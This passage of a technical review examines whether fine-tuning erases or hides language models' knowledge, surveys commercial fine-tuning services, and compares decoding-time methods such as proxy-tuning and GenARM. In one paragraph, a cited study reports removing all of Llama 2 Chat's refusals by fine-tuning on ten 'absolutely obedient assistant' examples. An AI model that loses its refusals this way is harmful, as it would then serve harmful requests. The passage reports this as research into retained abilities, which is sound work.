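| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 69.7 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
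| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| OpenMath2 8B (mathematics) | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a net gain of 0.6 points, yet it got wrong about a fifth of the questions that its base model had answered correctly. The balance of losses and gains varied by subject. The model lost 7.3 per cent and gained 19.3 per cent in mathematics, lost 20.6 and gained 10.8 in the category called "knowledge", and lost 25.3 and gained 3.9 in "culture".

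The names of these categories are misleading. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations. "Knowledge" combines general facts with counting objects and understanding short stories. Questions on history, law and other liberal arts test stored facts more directly, and on those the model lost 7.6 per cent and gained 9.8 per cent. In science and technology it lost 5.9 per cent and gained 15.1 per cent. So the two largest losses are weak evidence that instruction tuning removed a large share of the model's facts.

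The prompts also differed, with worked examples for the base models and an instruction to reason step by step before answering for the trained models. On MMLU, which supplied most of the mathematics and science questions, the base models answered without reasoning first. Some of the gains may therefore come from the extra reasoning, and better reasoning could also make up for a forgotten fact.

Many of the largest losses seem to involve the form of the answer. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number from the list of options when the test required a letter. Even in mathematics, OpenMath2's own subject, the share of questions counted as known fell from 30.5 to 15.0 per cent. The model more likely became worse at multiple-choice tests than at mathematics. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can record a failure to draw out knowledge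 as well as its loss, and that gains often reflect better access to knowledge already in the base model.

### Rewording the question

Rewording the prompt is the simplest way to check whether an answer survived fine-tuning. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) for the finding that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, Kotha and colleagues explain that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task it faces. Prompts seldom specify the task completely, so after heavy training on one kind of task, a model may treat prompts for other tasks as more of the same, even though it can still do those tasks.

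Harmon and colleagues found something similar in Qwen 2.5 Coder, which Alibaba made by continuing a base model's pretraining on code. When they used a chat prompt without examples, the model seemed to have forgotten a great deal. It might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, so the scoring program had trouble finding the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt greatly reduced the measured forgetting. The extra training was meant to specialise the model rather than align it, but tests of aligned models can go wrong in the same way.

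### Retraining briefly

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, first tested whether a little training could restore a model's lost refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every harmful request in their test. They trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant, and its refusal rate fell to zero. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals written by the original model then raised the rate to about 99 per cent. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch to recognise so many kinds of harmful request, so most of that ability had survived.

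However, refusing is a single general habit, whereas facts have to be stored separately. To test how well a model retains facts, Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them and trained it to answer questions about those people. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from almost 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 of 62,500 steps.

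They saved copies of the model throughout this training, then trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for the copy saved at step 150 and to 96 per cent for the one saved at the end. The recovery training did not include the test questions, so the model must still have stored most of their answers.

This recovery needed far more than ten training examples. It used half of the old question set, which covered 100,000 people, and few users of a finished model would have anything comparable. The model had also learned the original facts unusually well, because the researchers had trained it on them until it answered almost perfectly. An obscure fact that appeared a few times in ordinary pretraining might not survive as well.

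The changes in the weights help to explain the sudden fall. During the first 150 steps, the weights moved in nearly the same directions as when the model learned to answer the old questions, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that these steps mostly undid that learning. Later steps moved the lower layers in very different directions. Freezing some of the lower layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99 per cent. Mixing a fifth of the old questions into the new training raised accuracy on the old questions to 77 per cent, but neither method recovered all of the surviving knowledge.

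Hou and colleagues think this work explains only part of the forgetting that other studies report. That is reasonable, since the 96 per cent recovery comes from one artificial set of facts.

### Undoing changes to the weights

A third approach is to restore some of the original weights. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, after studying how the amount and familiarity of training data affect factual recall. They fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on short questions about places. Before training, they tested the base model on each fact using 21 wordings and sampled ten answers per wording. They sorted the facts into five groups by how often the model completed them correctly, from never to more than three quarters of the time.

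Each model trained for a single pass on facts from one group. The test score is the average accuracy over all five groups, including facts that the base model never got right. Ye and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at only 240 training examples, whichever group they came from, and that models trained on 1,920 scored up to 14 points lower. But the 14-point gap is between a model trained on 240 partly known facts and one trained on 1,920 unknown facts, so it combines the effect of more data with that of less familiar data.

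In their weight experiment, more data seriously harmed Llama 3 8B's accuracy only when the model knew little of it beforehand. Going from 240 to 1,920 examples of unknown facts lowered accuracy from 55.3 to 45.0 per cent. With facts that the base model got right between a quarter and half of the time, accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.3 to 58.8 per cent. With the best-known facts, it rose from 54.0 to 55.2 per cent, which contradicts the claim that every group peaks at 240 examples.

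Greater size did not protect the models. After training on 1,920 examples, Llama 3 70B scored 40.8 per cent if the facts were unknown to it and 54.9 per cent if they were partly known. Training on unknown facts also damaged what the models had known best. On those questions, Llama 3 8B scored 83.5 per cent after training on unknown facts and 93.2 per cent after training on well-known ones. Gekhman and colleagues had seen most of this kind of damage only after many passes through the data, but in these tests it appeared after one.

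Ye and colleagues next measured how far each fine-tuned model's predictions had moved from the base model's. For the best-known questions, they took the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scored highest as the start of an answer. They converted each model's logits for those tokens into probabilities and calculated the KL divergence between the two distributions. Using only ten tokens kept common words such as "the", which the base model often favoured, from dominating the comparison. Divergence fell as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples and then rose, most steeply with poorly known facts. Accuracy fell as divergence rose. This agrees with the link between divergence and forgetting in *RL's Razor*, though it is only a correlation.

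To find out which weight changes mattered, they ranked the weights by how much each had changed and restored the most altered ones to their original values. One per cent of the weights accounted for over 70 per cent of the total change, and 20 per cent accounted for about 92 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after training on 1,920 examples.

| Weights restored | Trained on unknown facts | Trained on partly known facts | Trained on well-known facts |
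|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 58.8 | 55.2 |
| 1% | 46.7 | 59.9 | 55.9 |
| 10% | 52.1 | 61.7 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 54.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 55.4 | 60.0 | 56.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Restoring a fifth of the weights improved all three models, and the one trained on unknown facts gained almost 10 points. Accuracy on the training questions also rose, so many of the changes had not helped the model learn its new material. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90 per cent of the updates were unnecessary. That figure refers to the total amount of change, which was concentrated in about a fifth of the weights, so it doesn't mean that a developer can safely restore 90 per cent of the weights.

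Restoring every weight would return the working base model, so the collapse at 60 per cent shows only that this mixture of old and new weights does not work, not that knowledge had disappeared. The share of weights that could safely be restored also varied with the data. With training facts from the two remaining groups, accuracy had already dropped to 22 and 7 per cent when 40 per cent of the weights were restored.

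Averaging a model's weights with those of its starting point also undoes part of the change, but it was no more dependable in Harmon and colleagues' tests. It helped one reasoning model slightly but made another repeat words and phrases, often without reaching an answer. Lin and colleagues had more success with averaging after RLHF. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the models they averaged were further apart than is usual in such work.

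These methods give weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than rewording does, because they bring back information from the original model. Restoring even 1 per cent of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model brings back 80 million numbers, and the recovered facts may have come from these rather than from the fine-tuned weights.

### A shared shift that hides many facts

Palit and colleagues undid a much smaller part of the change. They started with a transformer trained on two groups of invented people. For each kind of question, such as a person's home town, they divided the possible answers into two sets, one for group A and one for group B. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's set.

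Recall of group A collapsed early in this training. It partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, even though the model never saw group A again, and later slowly declined. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall of both old groups declined slowly, with no early collapse.

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's logits for an old fact $a$ into two parts:

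$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the list of logits after $t$ steps of fine-tuning, $c(t)$ is the average change over all group A facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is the change particular to the individual fact. Suppose the correct answer is Boston and its logit is 5, while Chicago has 3 and Paris, one of the new answers, has 1. If training adds 6 to the logits of all the new answers, Paris rises to 7 and the model answers wrongly. But Boston is still ahead of Chicago, and subtracting the common change makes it the top answer again. In the real model, subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse completely and left only the slow decline caused by $v_a(t)$.

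The common shift helps at first because it makes the whole set of new answers more likely. It gets in the way once the model has to tell the new people apart, because a transformer repeatedly rescales its internal state to a fixed size, and a large common component leaves less room for the details of each person. Training then reduces the shift, and many of the old answers return.

Palit and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo 2 1B, using facts that it answered correctly before training. When they taught it about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When they taught it which companies made certain real products, recall did not recover. The kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift probably stayed useful and training did not remove it.

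They then removed the largest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. One direction per matrix is unlikely to contain the details of many unrelated facts, so this is stronger evidence that the facts were still in the fine-tuned model than Ye and colleagues' test. The edit also removed some of what the model had newly learned. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on the new ones.

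Alignment data might cause a similar shift, since its answers often share a tone and format. This is a guess, because these experiments taught the models new facts and tested only one pretrained language model.

### Whether the lost answers are erased or hidden

The experiments are good evidence that a sudden fall in performance is often a loss of access to knowledge the model still has. Research on URIAL, a method that aligns base models through the prompt alone, supports this by finding that alignment mostly changes stylistic words. But fine-tuning may still erase some knowledge. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, slow changes specific to each fact kept accumulating, and correcting the shift shared across facts did not reverse them.

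A failed attempt to recover knowledge does not prove that it was erased, since a better prompt may exist. Successful recovery by retraining also needs a careful test, because the model may learn the missing answers again if the retraining data contain them or clues to them.

The difference between lost and recoverable knowledge matters to a user only if they can use a recovery method. Anyone can reword a question, but brief retraining requires access to the weights or a service that allows it, and undoing weight changes requires both the original and the fine-tuned versions. A customer of a closed model may therefore be unable to recover knowledge that a researcher with the weights could.

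Even rewording a prompt depends on noticing that the first answer is wrong. Researchers have the correct answers, so they know when to try another prompt. People usually ask a model because they don't know the answer, so they may accept a wrong one, especially if poor calibration makes the model sound certain.

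## Provider records and company reports: who can still fine-tune

Customers can fine-tune a closed model only if its provider sells the training as a service. The customer uploads examples or defines a reward, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result without receiving the weights. By late 2026 such services covered few of the leading models, and Pan and colleagues' claim that nobody can fine-tune a closed model had become closer to true.

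### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is ending its service in stages. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a public list of products due for retirement, gives three dates:

- On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July 2026, it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

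OpenAI was still expanding its fine-tuning service when it published *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Since May 2026, that post has opened with a notice of the service's closure.

Customers can keep using a model they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. For fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, that date was 23 October 2026. The replacements OpenAI recommends are not fine-tuned, so these customers have to use a prompt to reproduce what their training achieved.

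The same date applied to o4-mini, a reasoning model. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that the company offered supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. If that was still true in October, reinforcement learning on OpenAI's platform ended more than two months before the official closing date.

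OpenAI told developers in an email that it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because it was seeing fewer uses that needed it. It said newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI is well placed to know what its customers do, but some may have lost interest because the service offered only older models, not GPT-5.5. Customers also suspected other motives, and one guessed in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wanted to save money.

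The quoted explanation doesn't mention forgetting, so the closure is not evidence that fine-tuning was damaging customers' models. The explanation also covers only instructions and formats, which a prompt can usually describe. It doesn't cover companies that want a model to learn a large body of unpublished material.

### What Amazon and Google still offer

Sawers notes that customers can still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service for using models from several developers. But in July 2026, the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* was Claude 3 Haiku, in a version from March 2024. The other language models on the list were four of Amazon's Nova models and seven of Meta's Llama models. Customers could train the Llama models elsewhere, since anyone can download their weights.

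Google has continued to offer fine-tuning, but support for its newer models has lagged. In December 2025, Google Cloud offered it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's strongest models, and on several faster Flash models. The following spring, a customer with a production service running on fine-tuned copies of 2.5 Pro asked what to do in a Google forum post, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*. The customer expected Google to shut down 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2026 and could not yet fine-tune any Gemini 3 model.

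Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that this changed in May and June. Google opened supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to limited use on 20 May and reinforcement learning on Gemini 3.5 Flash on 15 June. It put supervised fine-tuning of both models into public preview on 22 June, five days after the date that worried the customer. Neither model succeeds 2.5 Pro in the Pro line.

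On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. It had released three Gemini 4 models earlier that month, with no mention of fine-tuning in their launch notes. Google customers could therefore fine-tune a recent model, but apparently not the newest or most capable one.

Google's customers also have less control over training than the researchers in the earlier experiments. For reinforcement learning, Google Cloud trains only LoRA adapters. Customers can save checkpoints during training and choose the best one, so they can stop before forgetting gets worse. They can also choose their examples carefully and mix in general ones. But without the weights, they can't average the model with its earlier version or restore the weights that changed most. They can still use the original model for anything the tuned version does badly, until Google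 retires it.

Google Cloud says its supervised fine-tuning leaves out a reasoning model's intermediate thinking, and recommends reinforcement learning to improve such models without making their reasoning worse. It gives no measurements, but the advice agrees with the self-distillation experiments, in which supervised training on answers without reasoning made a reasoning model less accurate. Like OpenAI, Google tells customers to find the best prompt first and fine-tune only if errors persist, although Google still sells fine-tuning.

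### Access to token probabilities

Customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model still see only what the provider's interface returns, which may not include the token probabilities that calibration checks and some decoding methods require.

Access to token probabilities can differ between models from one provider, so a company's general claim to support them is of little use. Google Cloud's release note for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon lists the file formats they accept but doesn't mention token probabilities. That omission is weak evidence that the models don't provide them. A team that depends on probabilities should request them from the exact model it plans to use, and test again when the provider replaces that model.

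Providers can restrict decoding in other ways. According to Google Cloud (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the values a customer sets for temperature, top-K and top-P, the usual settings for controlling how random a model's word choices are. A customer who wants several different answers, for example to pick the best of N, has to rely on the randomness Google has chosen.

### Renting the hardware

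Open-weight models avoid these restrictions, and customers can train them on hosted services such as Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab runs Tinker's machines, while the customer supplies the data, decides what counts as a good answer and writes the program that controls the training. The program calls four functions that generate text, compute gradients, update the weights and save the state of the run. Tinker launched in October 2025 with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families and has since added more than 20 others, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. Customers who leave OpenAI's service can therefore still train an OpenAI model, but not the one they trained there.

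Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar division of labour for SFT and reinforcement learning on models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Together also sells ready-made SFT and DPO jobs, which require less programming. Google sells training on other developers' models as well as its own. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers LoRA and full fine-tuning of models such as Llama 3.1.

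A team that rents still needs its own data and judgement. By Google Cloud's estimate, SFT typically takes hundreds to thousands of labelled examples, preference tuning a similar number of pairs, and reinforcement learning dozens to a few hundred prompts. These numbers are small, but the team has to write good examples, or a reward that the model cannot easily exploit, and then test abilities that the training was not supposed to change. Without those tests, it could see its target score rise and never notice the forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab's first customers were researchers already experienced in this work.

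### What happened at Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax software and owns the Reuters news agency, began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. The fine-tuning improved the tasks the company cared about but made the models worse at other things. The Data Exchange interviewed the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron, in *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026), and the interviewer described the company's experience in a newsletter, *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026).

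Lorica gives no figures for this loss and doesn't name the abilities that suffered. The account fits CapTrack, in which models trained with LoRA learned more law only when they also forgot more. But CapTrack is not independent confirmation, because Thomson Reuters researchers co-wrote it.

The company then trained an open-weight model much more thoroughly. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe starting from Qwen3.5-397B, which could already follow instructions and reason, and updating all its weights instead of training adapters. The first stage, done with Imperial College London, changed the model's values and produced a version called Snowdon. They then trained it on legal, tax and news material, and after that on examples, preferences and research tasks. The table gives some of their results as percentages.

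| Test | Original Qwen model | Snowdon, after value training | Thomson, after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 87.3 | 91.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |

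Chen, Parker and colleagues say their approach almost completely eliminates the forgetting common in narrow adaptation. Most scores rose, including several outside law, though political neutrality and long documents alone account for about half of the increase in the average. This is a good result for such extensive training, but some forgetting evidently remained, as coding fell 4 points and factuality fell 2.5 points.

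The step from Qwen to Snowdon is the most informative about the effects of alignment, because its purpose was to change the model's values. Political neutrality rose by 34 points, but factuality fell by 4.5 and robustness by more than 24. Later training recovered part of both losses. The fall in factuality does not necessarily mean that the model lost facts. The score on long documents rose by over 21 points, which is odd for a change of values. Something other than ability may have held down the original model's score. The developers also ran the comparison themselves.

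In *How we built Thomson*, Kardos-Nyheim (2026) argues that specialised training erodes a model's ability to follow instructions before it erodes the model's knowledge of the world. He heads the research group that built Thomson, but he relies on other people's research for this claim and gives no results from the company's early LoRA models. CapTrack only partly supports the claim: SFT on legal data clearly weakened instruction following in the Llama models, but only slightly in Gemma and Qwen.

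He also says that computing power was not the main constraint, although the group had an unusually large supply, with up to 368 of Nvidia's B200 processors. The final training run took only about 1 per cent of the total spending, and the other needs were harder to meet. Some three dozen engineers and scientists built the model. Senior lawyers worked full-time for months on lists of what a correct answer must contain, and others spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. Hiring experts also does not settle what the model should learn, because experts can disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a study in which three legal experts marked the same answers on a ten-point scale and differed by almost two points on average.

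### How far company accounts can be trusted

Prompting was not enough for C3 AI, a business software company whose programming system does not appear in public training data. According to Lorica, retrieving documents for the model gave a pass rate of 11 per cent on the company's coding test. Adding agents and tools brought leading models to about 60 per cent, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI trained its own model instead. This is a plausible exception to OpenAI's explanation, but Lorica gives no score for the trained model, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

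Lorica chose companies that train their own models. Its sample leaves out companies that tried and gave up, or found that a good prompt was enough, so these cases can't show how often fine-tuning damages a model or how often it is worth the trouble. The companies also have products to sell. Thomson Reuters changed the starting model, the data and the training method between its LoRA experiments and its Thomson model, and it had more expert help with Thomson. Its experience can't show that LoRA caused the early losses, or that using LoRA more carefully would have failed.

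### Which limit affects whom

Closed weights are the decisive limit for anyone who needs a particular leading model, however much money and data they have. Amazon's July list included no fine-tuning for the newest Claude, and Google's November launch notes mentioned none for Gemini 4. OpenAI will also offer no new fine-tuning from January 2027. Customers who need these models to behave differently have to rely on alternatives to retraining.

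Hardware matters much less than it did for a small team that can use an open-weight model, because the team can rent a training run. The team is more likely to lack good examples, or someone who can tell whether the model has become worse at other tasks. Hardware remains an obstacle for organisations that are not allowed to send their data to an outside service, since they have to run the training themselves.

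Staff and data are the main limits when an organisation wants to teach a model a whole field. Few have an archive and experts like those of Thomson Reuters. Even there, according to Lorica, the company's own model handles only about 5 to 10 per cent of the work that models do in CoCounsel, its legal assistant. CoCounsel still uses Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's models and several smaller ones for the rest.

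## Tests of alternatives that need access to the model's internals

A team with an open-weight model and modest hardware often can't train the model, but can still run it and change its logits or internal state as it generates text. Switching off a method of this kind restores the original model exactly, as does removing a LoRA adapter. Pan and colleagues claim that such methods preserve knowledge better than fine-tuning because they leave the weights unchanged. But altered logits or states can still spoil the answers users get while the method is on.

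### Borrowing the effect of tuning from a smaller model

Proxy-tuning copies the effect of fine-tuning from a small model to a large one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, ran three models on the same text: a large untuned model, a small tuned model, and the small model as it was before tuning. At each step they computed

$$s=s_{\text{large}}+\left(s_{\text{small, tuned}}-s_{\text{small, untuned}}\right)$$

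where each $s$ is a list of logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The difference in brackets is the change that tuning made to the small model.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The large model gives them logits of 2.0 and 1.0, so the first has a probability of 73 per cent. Tuning changes the small model's logits from 1.0 and 1.0 to 0.5 and 2.0. Adding these changes to the large model's logits gives 1.5 and 2.0, which reduces the first token's probability to 38 per cent. This is an improvement if the second token begins a refusal of a dangerous request. But if the first token is the right answer to a question about someone's birthplace and the second is a wrong one, the large model now favours the wrong answer instead of the right one, even though none of its weights have changed.

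Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the same arithmetic from the RLHF objective and called it emulated fine-tuning. The optimum of that objective multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. One can therefore treat any tuned model as the optimum for some reward, and recover that factor by dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the untuned model's. Emulated fine-tuning takes the factor from the small pair and applies it to the large model:

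$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{large}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

The derivation applies to whole answers, but the method rescales the probabilities at every token, so it only approximates the optimum. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model responds with a place, as the question requires, but lacks the knowledge to name the right city. The large untuned model has that knowledge but might reply with the year of his birth. Combining the two models can produce the right city.

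The models must share a vocabulary, because the formula adds scores token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining the models' predictions of the next byte. With this method, a proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 consistently did better than both the untuned model and the small tuned one.

Closed models are harder to proxy-tune. Liu and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but its API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could test only multiple-choice questions. They used questions about recent news and trained the small model on articles they had retrieved for those questions. Even under these favourable conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose only from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent.

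### How much of the gap proxy-tuning closes

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues guided the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the 7-billion-parameter model and its chat version, which Meta had aligned with SFT and RLHF. The table gives percentages.

| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions (win rate) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
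| School mathematics | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy-tuning closed a reported 88 per cent of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the large model, averaged over the five tests. This figure overstates the method's benefit, because the 7B chat model alone closes about 76 per cent of the gap by the same measure. The untuned model was also a weak baseline, since it received no worked examples and often failed to address the question. In mathematics, proxy-tuning closed only 53 per cent of the gap.

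Mitchell and colleagues used a stricter scale, on which the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. Emulated fine-tuning recovered nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy, averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts. It improved helpfulness less, which suggests that facts come mainly from large-scale pretraining and helpfulness from large-scale fine-tuning. GPT-4 did the fact-checking. It agreed with human checkers on whether an answer contained any error only 61 per cent of the time, but when Mitchell and colleagues examined 30 disagreements closely, they found GPT-4 right in 77 per cent of them.

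In a specialised field, a small model trained for that field may do no better when combined with a larger general model. A 7B model that Meta had trained for Python solved 68.9 per cent of HumanEval problems within ten attempts. When Liu and colleagues used it to guide the general 13B model, the combination solved 65.7 per cent.

### What proxy-tuning does to factual answers

Liu and colleagues suggest that proxy-tuning may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages, because 92.3 per cent of the proxy-tuned 70B model's written answers to TruthfulQA were true, compared with 85.8 per cent for the directly tuned chat version. But only 60 per cent of the untuned model's answers were true, which means that much of the improvement must have come from the tuning rather than from facts the large model had kept. On the multiple-choice questions, the chat version scored 9 points higher than the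 proxy-tuned model.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on the training questions of TriviaQA, which tests recall more directly. The untuned 70B model answered 45.2 per cent of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was 62.7 per cent with proxy-tuning, 63.1 per cent after full fine-tuning and 75.3 per cent after LoRA. Proxy-tuning, which leaves the large model's weights unchanged, therefore had no advantage in recall. Answers had to match the reference exactly, so part of each gain could come from learning to answer briefly. The training data was trivia, and alignment data might have done more harm.

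An analysis of individual tokens is more favourable to proxy-tuning, and suggests that it changes reasoning and style more than factual content. In the mathematics problems, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, but by only 0.056 on the right, where it states the result. On TruthfulQA, it raised probabilities most for words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

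Proxy-tuning can still make a model withhold what it knows. Liu and colleagues multiplied the logit difference by a strength $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 2. Higher values made the answers more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at $\alpha = 0.4$. They suggest that too much tuning makes the model decline more questions.

Rare tokens are another source of error. The formula is equivalent to multiplying the small tuned model's probability for a token by the ratio of the large untuned model's probability to the small untuned model's. If the large untuned model gives a token 0.1 per cent and the small one gives it 0.001 per cent, the ratio is 100, even though neither model may estimate such small probabilities well. Mitchell and colleagues tested filters that switch off the multiplication for unlikely tokens. The mildest filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer,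 but two stronger filters increased them to about 0.35.

*To Intervene or Not* (2026) examines a simpler method, which uses the base model's top token when that model is confident and an aligned model's top token otherwise. Results varied widely with the choice of aligned model, and several pairings did worse than the base model alone.

### Guiding each token with a reward model

The reward models used in RLHF score finished answers, but guiding a model as it writes requires a score for each possible next token. Some earlier methods applied an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, which it had never learned to judge. Others completed several candidate answers at every step, which is slow. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead trained a reward model that is itself a language model, so that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

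$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

Training on preference pairs makes this sum higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. During generation, GenARM combines the reward model $\pi_r$ with the frozen base model:

$$\pi(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t|x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the reward model gives them 20 and 80. With $\beta=1$ the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 27 and 73 per cent. With $\beta=2$ the reward model has less influence, and the probabilities are 43 and 57 per cent.

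Xu and colleagues prove that any reward can take this form without changing the optimum of the RLHF objective. As with emulated fine-tuning, the proof covers whole answers, but the method works token by token.

A 7B Llama model guided in this way did about as well as a copy trained with DPO, in GPT-4's judgement. GPT-4 preferred the guided model's answer to 48 per cent of 300 prompts and the DPO model's to 45 per cent. In a second experiment, a 7B reward model guided the SFT version of Tülu 2 70B, a predecessor of Tülu 3. This recovered more than 70 per cent of the difference in AlpacaEval win rate between the SFT and DPO versions, and did better than best-of-N with 16 answers.

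GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens, or about 57 milliseconds per token, with a 7B base model and a 7B reward model on one Nvidia A6000 GPU. A method that tries out continuations took about a second per token.

The reward model still has to be trained, but training 7 billion parameters takes far less compute than training 70 billion. A user who has several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, can change the balance between them without further training. *UniARM* (2026) develops a unified reward model for this purpose. Xu and colleagues evaluated preferences, not factual recall, so GenARM's tie with DPO doesn't show which model kept more of its knowledge.

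### Amplifying the effect of an instruction

Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, describe a method that needs neither a reward model nor a small tuned model. SDA stands for Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment, but it changes the output probabilities and not the internal state. The model first answers the question normally, and a stronger model, GPT-4.1 in the experiments, scores the answer out of 100. The model then generates a new answer. For each token it computes the probabilities twice, without an alignment instruction ($P_1$) and with one ($P_2$), and SDA exaggerates the difference:

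$$\log P=\log P_2+k\,a\left(\log P_2-\log P_1\right)$$

The factor $a$ is 0 when the first answer scored 100 and approaches 1 as the score falls, while $k$ sets the overall strength. If the first answer scored 50, $a$ is about 0.46. If the instruction alone would then raise the probability of one of two tokens from 40 to 60 per cent, SDA with $k=1$ raises it to 69 per cent. SDA also makes word choice less random wherever the instruction has a large effect.

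Across eight open-weight models, Xia and Deng report average gains of 64.4 per cent in helpfulness, 30 per cent in honesty and 11.5 per cent in harmlessness. These are wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so a gain of 30 per cent could mean 65 wins and 35 losses in a hundred. Judging by the detailed results, the helpfulness and honesty averages exclude cases in which the original model produced gibberish, but the harmlessness average includes them.

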